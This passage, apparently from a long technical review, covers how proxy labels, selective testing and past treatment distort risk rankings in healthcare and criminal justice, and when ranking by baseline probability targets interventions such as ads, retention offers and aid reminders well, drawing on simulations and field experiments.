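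AUROC within each group can fail to reveal this problem. A model may rank Black patients well against each other and white patients well against each other, yet place sick Black patients below healthy white ones. Chang and colleagues therefore also use the cross-AUC, the chance that a random sick patient from one group scores higher than a random healthy patient from the other. If it is much lower for one group's sick patients than for the other's, the ranking disadvantages that group.

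Training only on tested patients avoids the false negatives but brings back the problem Schubert and colleagues found in heart patients, where models failed on people doctors had not tested. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a compromise that first trains a model on tested patients and uses it to estimate the probability of disease for everyone else. The method then lowers this probability for untested patients who resemble the kind doctors usually test, and barely changes it for those who resemble the kind doctors rarely test. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

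In one set of Chang and Wiens's simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the population and tested the lower-risk group twice as often. Entering untested people as negative gave a median AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for Chang and Wiens's method and 0.815 for training on tested people alone. But their method was more dependable across different simulated patterns of disease, with a lowest AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training on tested people alone. They also used the records of 5,301 hospital patients, hiding some sepsis results to imitate biased testing. Their method reached a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full results.

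The method assumes that, among patients with the same features, group membership affects testing but not disease. It also provides no information about types of patients whom doctors never test.

### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

An accurate record can still mislead when treatment has changed the outcome. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe pneumonia data in which patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that the patients with asthma were in danger and gave them intensive care, which saved many of them. A model trained on these data predicted low risk for patients with asthma, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit could have withheld the care that had kept their risk low.

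Suppose the hospital wants to rank patients by their baseline θ(x), here the probability of death without intensive care. Let e(x) be the share of patients with features x who received intensive care, and β(x) its effect, which is negative when the care saves lives. If doctors' choices depend only on the features, the recorded risk is

r(x) = θ(x) + e(x)·β(x).

In a hypothetical hospital, intensive care cuts the risk of death from 20% to 5% for patients with asthma and from 10% to 4% for other patients. If 90% of the asthma patients and 10% of the others receive it, the recorded risks are 6.5% and 9.4%. The asthma patients rank lower, although they are in greater danger without intensive care and the hospital recorded every death correctly. The order flips when past care lowers the asthma patients' average risk by more than it lowers the other patients', and by a margin larger than the gap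 between the two groups' untreated risks. Here the reductions are 13.5 and 0.6 points, so the margin is 12.9 points and the gap is 10.

The natural remedy is to train only on patients who did not receive the care, but they must be comparable to the patients who did. The few asthma patients whom doctors did not send to intensive care may have been the mildest cases.

Treatment can also raise a proxy. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the 2019 study's setting. Among patients without high medical need, cost wrongly marked 64% of those enrolled in the programme as high-need, compared with 37% of those not enrolled. Among patients with high need, it missed 13% of those enrolled and 39% of those not enrolled. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision raises the costs of people in the programme. But the hospital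 had enrolled people largely because their predicted costs were high, so some of the difference would exist even if the programme had no effect on costs.

### How an extra feature can make the ranking worse

Analysts usually give a model every feature they have, expecting the useless ones to have little effect. This makes sense when the model predicts the true quantity. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that it also makes sense when the proxy equals the true quantity plus noise unrelated to the features. It can fail when the proxy's error depends on a feature being added.

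Let M be the true quantity. Let p(X) be the expected proxy given the existing features, and p(X, Z) the expected proxy after the analyst adds a feature Z. Adding Z changes each prediction by D = p(X, Z) − p(X). Among people with the same X these changes average zero, so expanding the squares gives

E[(p(X, Z) − M)²] − E[(p(X) − M)²] = E[D²] − 2·E[Cov(D, M | X)].

The left side is the increase in squared error on the true quantity. E[D²] is positive if the new feature changes any predictions, so the error rises if D also has zero or negative covariance with M among people with the same X. When the prediction is linear in Z, the error rises if, after accounting for X, Z is related to the proxy and the true quantity in opposite directions, or only to the proxy.

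Squared error does not measure order, but the same thing can happen to a ranking. People with the same X are tied until Z is added to the model. The model then ranks those with the higher expected proxy above the others, although in this case they have the lower expected true quantity.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has no effect on whether they commit crimes, the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. That person is therefore less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict future arrests will therefore rank the two in the wrong order for risk of offending.

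In a mathematical version, all variables have a variance of 1, policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and past and future behaviour have a covariance of 0.4. Among people with the same past arrests, policing has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour. A score based on past arrests alone has a correlation of 0.16 with future behaviour. Adding neighbourhood lowers the correlation to 0.03, because the score then ranks people mainly by where they live. If neighbourhood also affects behaviour, including it starts to improve the ranking once that effect reaches about 0.28.

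Arrest records can't show how strong that effect is, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county and simulated future offending under different assumptions. Leaving out location gave a higher AUROC when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, but including it was better when those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

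Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this more directly with a synthetic medical dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their patient records. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 features and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions, however many patients the programme could take, and also selected more Black patients.

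Race itself can be a harmful feature of this kind. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, added it to a cost model trained on the same synthetic data. At the 55th percentile, Black and white patients with equal scores then had equal costs, so the model looked fairer when judged by cost. But the gap in chronic conditions between the two groups widened. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so a model that uses race can lower their scores further.

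### Correcting label error, treatment and selection together

Guerdan and colleagues developed a method for data in which the label contains errors, treatment affects the outcome, and past decisions determined who received treatment. It estimates the true outcome under one chosen option, such as no enrolment. The analyst trains the model on people who received that option and gives more weight to those who resemble the people who did not. The method also adjusts the penalty for each prediction so that label errors cancel out on average.

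This correction needs the label's false-positive and false-negative rates, which the analyst cannot estimate from the data alone. Guerdan and colleagues estimate them with what they call anchors. Suppose the analyst knows that some unenrolled patients certainly have no medical need and others certainly do. If the probability of a positive label among unenrolled patients ranges from 5% to 60%, the false-positive rate is 5% and the false-negative rate is 40% (100% minus 60%). If other research has established the true share of people in need, that share can replace one of the anchors.

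The method also relies on these assumptions:

- The error rates may differ between treated and untreated people, but within each group they are the same whatever a person's features, and they add up to less than 1.
- The features include everything that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome.
- Everyone had some chance of receiving either option.

The assumption of constant error rates is hard to reconcile with the 2019 study, in which the relation between cost and illness differed by race. Guerdan and colleagues note that their method can be combined with others that let error rates vary, but an analyst would then have to establish the rates for each group.

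In simulations with known outcomes, the method classified 73 to 75% of people correctly when given the true error rates, and 65 to 69% when it estimated them. A model trained on the true outcome under the chosen option classified 77% correctly. A model that ignored treatment classified only about 61% correctly, even though it was trained on true outcomes.

These figures measure classification, and a hospital that only needs to rank people may not need the full method. If error rates are constant among untreated people, a model trained on their uncorrected labels already ranks everyone's baseline correctly, for the reason given in the previous section. Under the method's assumptions, then, separating treated from untreated people is most of what a ranking by baseline requires.

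The label correction matters more if the hospital ranks patients by treatment effect. Suppose staff record half of all cases among untreated patients and 90% among treated ones, with no false positives. Treatment lowers one patient's true risk from 60% to 30% and another's from 20% to 5%. The first patient's recorded risk falls by 3 points (from 30% to 27%) and the second's by 5.5 points (from 10% to 4.5%), so the second ranks first even though their true risk falls by only 15 points, compared with 30 for the first.

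### Does a new label just bring a different error?

Measures of health, which seem the obvious replacement for cost after the 2019 findings, have errors too. A chronic condition counts only after a diagnosis, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker, so more of their conditions may have gone unrecorded. A simple count of conditions also gives obesity the same weight as cancer. Avoidable cost, another possible proxy, depends partly on whether patients can get ordinary care before their illness becomes an emergency.

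Missed diagnoses are less worrying than equal weights. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the count of conditions understates their need, as cost does, so switching from cost to the count would correct too little. Weighting every condition equally could rank Black patients either too low or too high. Obesity appears in 18% of Black patients' yearly records and 7% of white patients', while cancer appears in 6% and 7%. If cancer patients need the programme much more than people with obesity do, the count could rank some Black patients too high.

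Among the 2019 models, the chronic-conditions model selected a group with a larger share of conditions than the total-cost model did (14.8% rather than 10.5%). The group's share of total costs was lower (12.1% rather than 16.5%), but its share of avoidable costs was almost the same (18.2% rather than 18.7%). Obermeyer and colleagues note that programmes like this work mainly by preventing medical crises and can even increase spending on primary care. A hospital that wants to prevent crises therefore loses little by changing the label.

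But these comparisons judge one imperfect label by another, and each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. The manufacturer's attempted fix has the same problem. In the manufacturer's own data on 3,695,943 patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. However, the number of chronic conditions is close to the health outcome that the developers had added to the label.

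Mhasawade and colleagues assume that chronic conditions are an unbiased proxy, and acknowledge that their approach needs at least one such proxy to expose a biased one. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compared labels using AEq, a measure based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among patients predicted to be at high risk, AEq differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups still differed under every label. So a label that is better for the automatic cutoff at the 97th percentile may still cause problems further down the list, where the hospital asks doctors to consider patients for the programme.

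Blood pressure and blood sugar are more independent evidence because they do not require a doctor to enter a diagnosis, although someone still has to measure them. They support the finding that cost ranked Black patients too low. A hospital could check whether the chronic-conditions model now ranks Black patients too high or still too low by comparing these measurements between Black and white patients with equal scores on that model.

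## Predicting behaviour without the intervention to find whom it would help

A streaming service can phone only 5% of its subscribers before their contracts end, and it wants to phone those a call would persuade to renew. It has never run an experiment, so it cannot estimate the effect of a call, β(x). But it has years of records on subscribers who got no call, and from these it can predict how likely each person is to renew without one. This is the baseline, θ(x). Even a perfectly accurate baseline is only a proxy, because the service wants to rank people by β(x).

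It isn't obvious whether to call the subscribers least likely to renew first or those most likely to. The least likely have the most room for improvement, but many may be impossible to persuade. The most likely are well disposed to the service, but most will renew without a call. To choose between them, the service needs some idea of how a call affects the decision to renew.

### The threshold model

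Economists have a standard model for yes-or-no choices. Each person has an inclination to act, which is the sum of a part that depends on the person's features, μ(x), and a random part, ε, that nobody can predict. The person acts if the sum is above zero. The intervention adds a shift, δ, to the inclination:

Y(0) = 1 if μ(x) + ε > 0, and 0 otherwise

Y(1) = 1 if μ(x) + δ + ε > 0, and 0 otherwise

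Suppose ε has the same distribution for everybody, and its density f is symmetric around zero and falls steadily on both sides. Let F(z) be the probability that ε is at most z. The baseline is the probability that ε exceeds −μ, which by symmetry equals F(μ). With the intervention, the probability is F(μ + δ). Hence

θ = F(μ) and β = F(μ + δ) − F(μ).

If an intervention raises a person's inclination to act by δ, and people act when their inclination exceeds 0, then its effect is the probability that the person's inclination without it lies between −δ and 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare the problem to choosing whom to push into a swimming pool. Someone far from the edge will stay dry after a light push, and someone right at the edge may be about to jump in anyway.

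If the shift is the same for everyone, the baseline determines the effect completely. F is strictly increasing, so each baseline corresponds to exactly one value of μ, namely F⁻¹(θ), and

β = F(F⁻¹(θ) + δ) − θ.

As μ increases, the effect changes at the rate f(μ + δ) − f(μ). Since f is highest at zero, this rate is positive when μ + δ is closer to zero than μ, that is, when μ < −δ/2. The effect therefore rises with the baseline up to the effect peak, θ = F(−δ/2), and falls beyond it.

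For any positive shift, the intervention's effect peaks where the probability of acting without it is below 50%. A person at exactly 50% is as likely to be just above the threshold as just below it, and the intervention does nothing for people already above it. The effect is largest for a person whose likely inclinations centre half a shift below the threshold, because that is the middle of the range where the intervention changes behaviour.

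The most common choice for F is the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A shift of δ then multiplies everyone's odds of acting by e^δ, which is about 1.65 for a shift of 0.5.

| Baseline | Odds without the intervention | Odds with it | Probability with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 15.5% | 5.5 points |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 29.2% | 9.2 points |
| 44% | 0.79 | 1.30 | 56.4% | 12.4 points |
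| 80% | 4.00 | 6.59 | 86.8% | 6.8 points |

The peak for this shift is at F(−0.25), or about 44%. If an intervention is meant to prevent something, such as a return to hospital, the same calculation applies to the probability of staying out, so the peak is at a risk of about 56%.

### Which end of the list to start from

When every baseline is below the peak, people with higher baselines have larger effects, so ranking from the highest baseline to the lowest gives the correct order. This is usually true of purchases, since most people who see an advertisement are unlikely to buy. When every baseline is above the peak, the correct order is from lowest to highest. This is often true of subscription renewals, because most customers stay. Fernández-Loría and Loría use this to explain why advertisers target the people most likely to buy while retention teams target the customers least likely to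 stay, two established practices that look contradictory.

Neither direction works for a population that straddles the peak. In the table, ranking from the highest baseline down puts the person at 80% ahead of the person at 44%, who would gain nearly twice as much. Ranking from the lowest up starts with the person at 10%, who would gain least. The correct order goes by distance from the peak, measured on the scale of μ:

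score = −|F⁻¹(θ) + δ/2|.

This formula requires the size of the shift, which cannot be calculated from baselines alone. An organisation without an experiment can instead rank people by how close their baselines are to 50%. The Marketing + Media Alliance, a trade body, similarly recommends that advertisers target "movable middles", people whose probability of buying a brand is roughly 20 to 80%.

Ranking by closeness to 50% places the peak effect at μ = 0, when it is at −δ/2. In the table, people at 20% and 80% rank equally, although their effects are 9.2 and 6.8 points. Such mistakes usually reduce the total effect only slightly. Suppose the organisation can treat half the population. The best ranking selects an interval of μ centred on the peak, and the people at its two ends have equal effects. If the centre is slightly off, the organisation replaces a few people just inside one end with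 a few just outside the other. The number of people replaced and the difference in effect per replacement are both roughly proportional to the error, so the loss grows with the square of the error.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues prove that, at any capacity, an error of d in the centre lowers the benefit per member of the population by at most

g·L·d²,

where g is the highest density of people at any value of μ and L is the steepest slope of the effect curve. Ranking by closeness to 50% has d = δ/2, so halving the shift cuts the bound to a quarter or less. The ranking also tolerates some kinds of inaccurate prediction. If a model is overconfident and doubles everyone's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the order does not change, because a baseline of 50% has log-odds of zero and stays where it is. If the model overstates everyone's log-odds by the same amount, the centre moves.

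The advertising company Criteo randomly assigned about 14 million users to see ads or not. The average effect on visits to the advertiser's site roughly followed the predicted curve. It rose with the baseline, peaked between 40 and 50%, and fell to nearly zero above 70%. A common-shift model fitted to the treated users put the peak at 47%. The model closely matched the rising part of the curve, but the real effects fell faster above the peak than it predicted.

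Only 1.8% of Criteo's users had a baseline chance of visiting above 50%, so the choice between ranking by highest baseline and ranking by closeness to 50% matters mainly for small campaigns. If the advertiser could treat 1% of users, treating those closest to 50% would bring 0.61 extra visits per 1,000 users in the population. Treating those with the highest baselines would bring only 0.29, because many of them would have visited anyway. If the advertiser could treat 10% or more, both rankings would select almost the same people.

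### Amenability, a more general condition

Fernández-Loría and Loría also look for conditions that do not depend on a threshold. They suppose that each person has some hidden degree of amenability, A, meaning a readiness to be influenced by the intervention. For an advertisement, A might be interest in the product. Let S be the behaviour that the score predicts, such as buying without seeing the ad. They set two conditions on S:

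- **Mediation:** E[S | A, X] = E[S | A]. Among people with the same amenability, the features say nothing more about S.
- **Monotonicity:** E[S | A] always rises with A or always falls with it. If it falls, the organisation reverses the ranking.

Mediation fails if some features predict purchases for reasons unrelated to persuasion. For example, a customer with a standing monthly order is very likely to buy, but an advertisement may make no difference to them.

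A further premise is that the intervention has a larger effect on person i than on person j exactly when i's amenability stochastically dominates j's, in the same sense as for patients' need.

Suppose i has the larger effect, so that i's amenability dominates j's, and suppose g(A) = E[S | A] rises with A. Dominance means that any increasing function of amenability has a higher average for i than for j, so E[g(A) | xᵢ] is greater than E[g(A) | xⱼ]. By mediation, these averages equal the two people's expected values of S, which the scores estimate, so i ranks above j.

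The conclusion depends mostly on the premise, which is a strong assumption. Dominance leaves many pairs of people unordered, as it did for the dialysis patient and the patient waiting for a biopsy result. The premise rules out such pairs unless the intervention would have equal effects on both people. An invented example shows what can go wrong when the premise doesn't hold.

| Interest in the product | Chance of buying without the ad | Effect of the ad |
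|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 points |
| Some | 2% | 3 points |
| Strong | 10% | 5 points |

One customer certainly has some interest, so their baseline chance of buying is 2%, and the ad adds 3 percentage points. Another customer's browsing history comes from a shared computer, so their interest is equally likely to be none or strong. Their baseline is 5%, and the ad adds 2.5 points on average. Purchases depend only on interest and rise with it, so mediation and monotonicity both hold, and the ad's effect also rises with interest. But because neither customer's interest dominates the other's, ranking by baseline can mislead, and here it puts the second customer first even though the ad would do more for the first.

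The premise is more plausible when features shift the whole distribution of amenability up or down without changing its spread. In the threshold model, features shift the distribution of inclination this way, but inclination can stand in for amenability only at baselines below the one where the effect peaks. For example, the distribution of inclination is higher for someone with a baseline of 80% than for someone at 20%, but the intervention has a smaller effect on the person at 80%.

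When Fernández-Loría and Loría apply their theorem to the threshold model, they define amenability as the probability, given the features, that a person's inclination lies between −δ and 0, which is the effect itself. The premise then holds automatically, and mediation and monotonicity together mean only that the baseline rises or falls steadily with the effect, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish. The argument in this case actually depends on the shape of the effect curve. The general conditions are more useful for finding reasons for doubt, by asking what else the predicted behaviour depends on and whether some people's interest is much more uncertain than others'.

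### A check for rare outcomes

An organisation without an experiment can still check whether everyone is likely to be below the effect peak. At the peak, the baseline is F(−δ/2) and the probability with the intervention is F(δ/2). By symmetry these add up to 1, so the largest effect, β_max, equals 1 minus twice the baseline at the peak. Rearranging gives

baseline at the peak = (1 − β_max)/2.

The organisation doesn't know β_max, but it may be able to name an effect, b, that the intervention surely cannot exceed. If θ_max is the highest baseline in the population, ranking from the highest baseline down is correct when

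θ_max < (1 − b)/2.

For example, if nobody's probability could rise by more than 10 points, every baseline must be below 45%. Overestimating b is safe because it only makes the check stricter.

For common outcomes, the lowest baseline must instead be above (1 − b′)/2, where b′ is a lower bound on the intervention's largest effect. An organisation that has no idea how large the effects are can set b′ to 0, which requires every baseline to be above 50%.

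Fernández-Loría and Loría, who propose the check, assume the following:

- The intervention shifts everyone's inclination by the same positive amount.
- The random part of the inclination has a logistic distribution. The inequality itself holds for any symmetric distribution of the kind described above.
- The predicted baselines are accurate. This is hard to guarantee for the single highest prediction, on which the check depends.

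A population that fails the check can still be safe to rank for a particular capacity. The person with the highest baseline has the same effect as somebody below the peak. As long as the cutoff is below that second person's baseline, everyone above the cutoff has a larger effect than everyone below it. With logistic noise, the cutoff must be below

1 / (1 + R²·θ_max/(1 − θ_max)), where R = (1 + b)/(1 − b).

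Fernández-Loría and Loría try this on Criteo's data, with purchases as the outcome. The predicted probability of buying was at most 16% for 99% of users. Ranking those users from the highest baseline down passes the check even if the ads could raise someone's probability by up to 68 percentage points. But the prediction was 70% at the 99.99th percentile, so the order may be wrong at the very top.

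The check on whether the top 1% would still be the right people assumes that no effect exceeds 1 percentage point, which looks too low. About 0.3% of users bought something, and the ads added about 0.1 points on average, so the ads must have raised the odds of buying by around half. If they raised everyone's odds by that much, the largest effect would be about 10 points. With 70% as the highest baseline, the formula allows cutoffs up to 29% if the bound b is 1 point and up to 22% if it is 10 points. The top 1% has a cutoff of 16%, so the conclusion holds with either bound.

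### Fixing the order with one coefficient

A small experiment can replace these guesses about the peak with an estimate. The analyst starts from the predicted baseline, θ̂(x), and adds a single coefficient for the intervention:

log-odds of the outcome = log-odds of θ̂(x) + δ·T,

where T is 1 for people who receive the intervention and 0 for everyone else. The first term comes from existing records of untreated people and stays fixed, so the experiment only has to supply δ. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used a correction of this kind to decide which students should get reminders about financial aid.

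If the baselines are already known, the analyst needs outcomes only from treated people, and chooses the δ that makes the predicted number of outcomes among them equal the actual number. Suppose the streaming service phones 150 randomly chosen subscribers, whose baselines are spread evenly on the log-odds scale from 10% to 80%. Without a call, about 63 of them would renew. If 78 renew, the estimated δ is about 0.5, and the effect of a call peaks at a baseline of 44%.

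A sample of 150 is enough because everyone in it contributes to the same estimate of δ. The standard error of δ is about 0.18 here, and the peak moves half as much as δ, so the estimated peak is typically off by about 2 percentage points. As with ranking by closeness to 50%, a small error in the peak does little harm.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated 3,000 such experiments, with a common shift of 0.5 and baselines from 10 to 80%. They scored each ranking by normalized Qini, given here as a percentage.

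| Ranking | Experimental data | Normalized Qini |
|---|---|---|
| Highest baseline first | None | 25% |
| Closeness to 50% | None | 88% |
| Distance from the estimated peak | 150 treated people | 99% |

You can therefore get most of the improvement over the plain baseline ranking without an experiment. Reaching 99% by estimating each group's effect separately, without the curve, took about 650,000 treated people.

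These figures describe favourable conditions, because the simulated people followed the same logistic model that the correction assumes and the analyst knew their baselines exactly. When the analyst had to estimate the baselines from the same data, the corrected ranking scored 89% with 3,000 observations and needed 30,000 to reach 99%. Nearly all of the extra data was needed to estimate the baselines. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half of them treated, the score fell to 58% when the analyst had to estimate only the baselines, but was 99.6% when the analyst had to estimate only the shift. The streaming service has years of records, so it can benefit from a small trial. An organisation without records has to collect them first, and should leave most of the people in its experiment untreated.

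The one-coefficient model also forces its predicted effects into a fixed pattern, whatever the true effects are. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a very large trial of a treatment that halves every patient's risk, with risks spread evenly between 1 and 99%. The treatment lowers a 90% risk by 45 percentage points and a 50% risk by 25, so ranking patients by risk is correct. The one-coefficient model's best fit to this trial cuts everyone's odds to about a fifth. It predicts a reduction of 26 points for the patient at 90% and 34 for the patient at 50%, which reverses their order. More data would not help, because the trial is already large enough to estimate the coefficient precisely.

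Philipona and colleagues show that adding a second coefficient, which lets the shift depend on the baseline log-odds, makes the predictions much more accurate. This coefficient is also easy to estimate. In every scenario they simulated with 500 participants, a model of this type predicted effects at least as accurately as one with a separate treatment coefficient for each of six patient characteristics. They measured the size of the errors, not the order of the patients, so this is only indirect evidence about ranking.

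A more flexible approach estimates the average effect at each baseline without assuming a shape for the curve, then ranks people by that average. If the averages are accurate, no other ranking based on the baseline alone can do better. This approach also works when the random part of the inclination is not symmetric. For example, under the complementary log-log, a common asymmetric model, the effect of a weak intervention peaks at a baseline of about 63%. In the Criteo data, however, a flexible curve did worse than the single coefficient in small experiments, and no better once there were about 300,000 treated users.

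### Strong, uneven and harmful interventions

Ranking by closeness to 50% works only if the shift is modest. With a logistic shift of 2, which multiplies the odds by more than seven, the largest gain is at a baseline of 27%. People with a baseline of 10% then gain 35 points and people at 80% gain 17, but closeness to 50% puts the people at 80% first. In the simulated population with baselines from 10 to 80%, this ranking did slightly worse than random selection, while starting from the lowest baseline scored 78%. The baselines look the same whether the shift is 0.5 or 2, so an organisation can learn which ranking to use only from experience with the intervention. The one-coefficient correction still works here because the shift, though strong, is equal for everyone.

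Shifts that differ between people harm the ranking only in some patterns. If the shifts depend on the baseline alone, people with the same baseline have the same effect, so the baseline is enough to rank people by effect. For example, customers who care more about price may be less likely to renew and also more responsive to a discount. Ranking customers from the lowest baseline up then works even better than it would with a common shift.

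The opposite pattern, in which an offer has more influence on customers who are already likely to stay, can reverse the order. Fernández-Loría and Loría suspect that this is common in customer retention, because discounts and loyalty rewards often appeal most to people who already like the product. Suppose an offer raises the log-odds of renewing by 0.1 for a customer with a 70% chance of renewal and by 0.5 for a customer with a 90% chance. Their chances rise by 2.1 and 3.7 percentage points, so the retention team should start with the customer who is more likely to stay. Fernández-Loría and Loría consider the problem less serious in advertising. Ads may also work best on people who are already interested, but advertising teams already rank people from the highest baseline to the lowest.

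Marafino and colleagues estimate that the hospital programme at Kaiser Permanente helped patients at 15 to 35% risk the most. This does not fit a common shift either, because a common shift towards staying out of hospital would have its largest effect on patients with a risk above 50%. If the estimates are right, the programme shifted the sickest patients less than the others.

Ranking people by baseline cannot account for shifts that vary among people with the same baseline. Take two people at 20%, one with a shift of 0.2 and the other with a shift of 0.8. The first gains 3.4 points and the second 15.7, but they have the same score. Such differences are the forgone heterogeneity, and they matter most near the threshold. At a baseline of 1%, the same two shifts give effects of 0.2 and 1.2 points, so choosing the wrong person reduces the gain by only 1 point.

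Fernández-Loría and colleagues added such variation to their simulation by giving the shifts of people with the same baseline a standard deviation of 0.2, while keeping the average shift at 0.5. The baseline then failed to explain 75% of the variation in effects, and with 150 treated people the corrected ranking scored 50%, down from 99%. Estimating the average shift more precisely cannot recover the rest. That requires learning how people with the same baseline differ, which usually takes a much larger experiment.

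Ranking people by how close their chance of acting is to 50% is riskier when the intervention harms some of them, because people near 50% are easy to move in either direction. A message that urges people to vote may encourage supporters of one party and put off supporters of another. For someone with a 44% chance of voting, a shift of 0.5 in log-odds raises that chance by 12.4 points, and a shift of −0.5 lowers it by 11.7. Someone with a 1% chance gains 0.6 points or loses 0.4. The top of the ranking therefore includes both the people the message could help most and those it could hurt most. A campaign that expects both reactions needs to know which party each person supports more than it needs to know how likely they are to vote.

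## What field experiments found about ranking by predicted risk

Few organisations have run two rankings side by side. Most of the evidence comes from trials that gave an intervention to randomly chosen people, whatever their risk. Researchers later used these trials to estimate what would have happened if only the people at the top of a given ranking had received it. Because assignment was random, the top half of any ranking includes some people who got the intervention and some who did not, and the difference between their outcomes estimates the effect in that half. One trial can therefore test many rankings, including ones devised later.

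### Reminders to renew student aid

US college students have to renew their federal financial aid application every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen community-college students who had not renewed by February. Some messages gave the room number and opening hours of an office that helps with the form, and others warned students that they would probably pay more for college if they did not renew. The remaining students got only the college's usual emails. The experiment covered more than 53,000 students. The extra messages raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, a gain of 6.4 percentage points, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

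Athey and colleagues asked which students the university should have contacted if it could reach only half of them. They used the 2017 data because half of that year's 25,167 students were in the control group, compared with 14% in 2018. One set of rankings used each student's predicted chance of filing without the messages. Another used a causal forest, which builds thousands of decision trees. Each tree splits students into groups whose responses to the messages differ as much as possible. The forest then estimates the messages' effect on a student using data from the students who most often land in the same groups. Every student's score came from models trained on other students, so a student's own outcome could not influence their score.

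| Who gets the messages | Share of the full gain kept when treating half |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Random half | 50% |
| Largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60 to 77%) |
| Largest effects according to a simple curve fitted to the baseline | 75% (95% interval 67 to 84%) |

The simple curve is close to the one-coefficient correction from the previous section. A hybrid model that also used the causal forest's estimates did about as well or slightly worse. The intervals for the last two rows overlap, so the evidence that both beat a random half is stronger than the evidence for which of them is better.

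Sending reminders first to the students least likely to file did worse than choosing students at random at every capacity, although these students seem to need the reminder most. Prioritizing those most likely to file did well, and beat the causal forest for large groups.

Where the students fell on the effect curve explains much of this. If the messages shifted everyone's inclination equally, the rise from 37% to 43% implies a shift of roughly 0.27 in log-odds, and the effect is largest for students with a baseline probability of about 47%. Most students were probably below that and some were above it. In such a population, the best order starts with students near 47%. Ranking from the highest baseline down is a fair substitute, but ranking from the lowest up nearly reverses the best order.

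The messages also had less effect on students who had dropped out of college during the year, though they could still apply for the next year's aid. Splitting students by whether they were still enrolled separated large effects from small ones about as well as the causal forest did. Dropouts were presumably also unlikely to file without a message, so ranking the least likely filers first would have put many people with little reason to file near the top. Ranking by predicted or actual enrolment still did worse than the simple curve, so the effects must also have varied among the students who stayed.

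### Customers who may leave

Companies that want to keep customers usually rank them by churn risk, the predicted chance that they will cancel or fail to renew. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested this practice with two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some members' renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their accounts. Ascarza estimated each customer's response from their past behaviour and characteristics, then compared targeting the most responsive customers with targeting those at highest risk of churning.

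Choosing customers by their predicted response to a retention offer lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by their predicted risk of leaving, according to the award citation in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. In some cases, sending the offer to the riskiest customers made more of them leave. Neither company ran one campaign under each ranking; these comparisons are simulations based on the two experiments' data, as Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”*.

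The common-shift model does not predict this result, because it favours ranking by churn risk when most customers would stay anyway. If most of these two companies' customers would have stayed, as is typical, the offers must have shifted the riskiest ones less than the others or made them more likely to leave. This fits with what Fernández-Loría and Loría suspect, that discounts and gifts appeal most to people who already like the product.

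Retention offers can backfire. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a company encouraged customers to switch to the pricing plan that would cost them least. Within three months, 10% of the customers who got this advice had left, compared with 6% of those who did not. If the advice raised everyone's odds of leaving by the same factor, about 1.74, a customer's risk would rise from 2% to 3.4%, or from 30% to 43%. Ranking by risk would then aim the campaign at the customers it was most likely to drive away.

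In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecommunications provider identified customers who were likely to leave and randomly chose some of them for a list of people to phone. Being on the list lowered churn by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%, so about 83% of these customers would have stayed without being on it. The calls helped this group, but the result cannot support ranking by risk because there is no estimate of how the same call would have affected other customers.

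A company may not want to rank customers by an offer's effect on churn either, because the customers it persuades most often are not always the most profitable to persuade (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021, *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*). The method in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by how much an offer changes their later cash flow, net of the offer's cost, and penalises the model more for mistakes about customers with more money at stake. In two field experiments, it produced more profitable campaigns than competing models. The true outcome in this case is profit, and churn risk and response to the offer are both proxies for it.

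### Patients at high risk or high cost

Doctors usually decide whom to treat for high blood pressure based on patients' risk. In a 2023 study reviewed in *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa compared this with treatment based on expected benefit. They used two trials, identified in *Machine learning in hypertension* as SPRINT and ACCORD BP, which had randomly assigned patients to intensive or standard blood pressure control. The high-risk rule would give intensive treatment to everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 mmHg, while the high-benefit rule would give it to everyone for whom a causal forest predicted a benefit.

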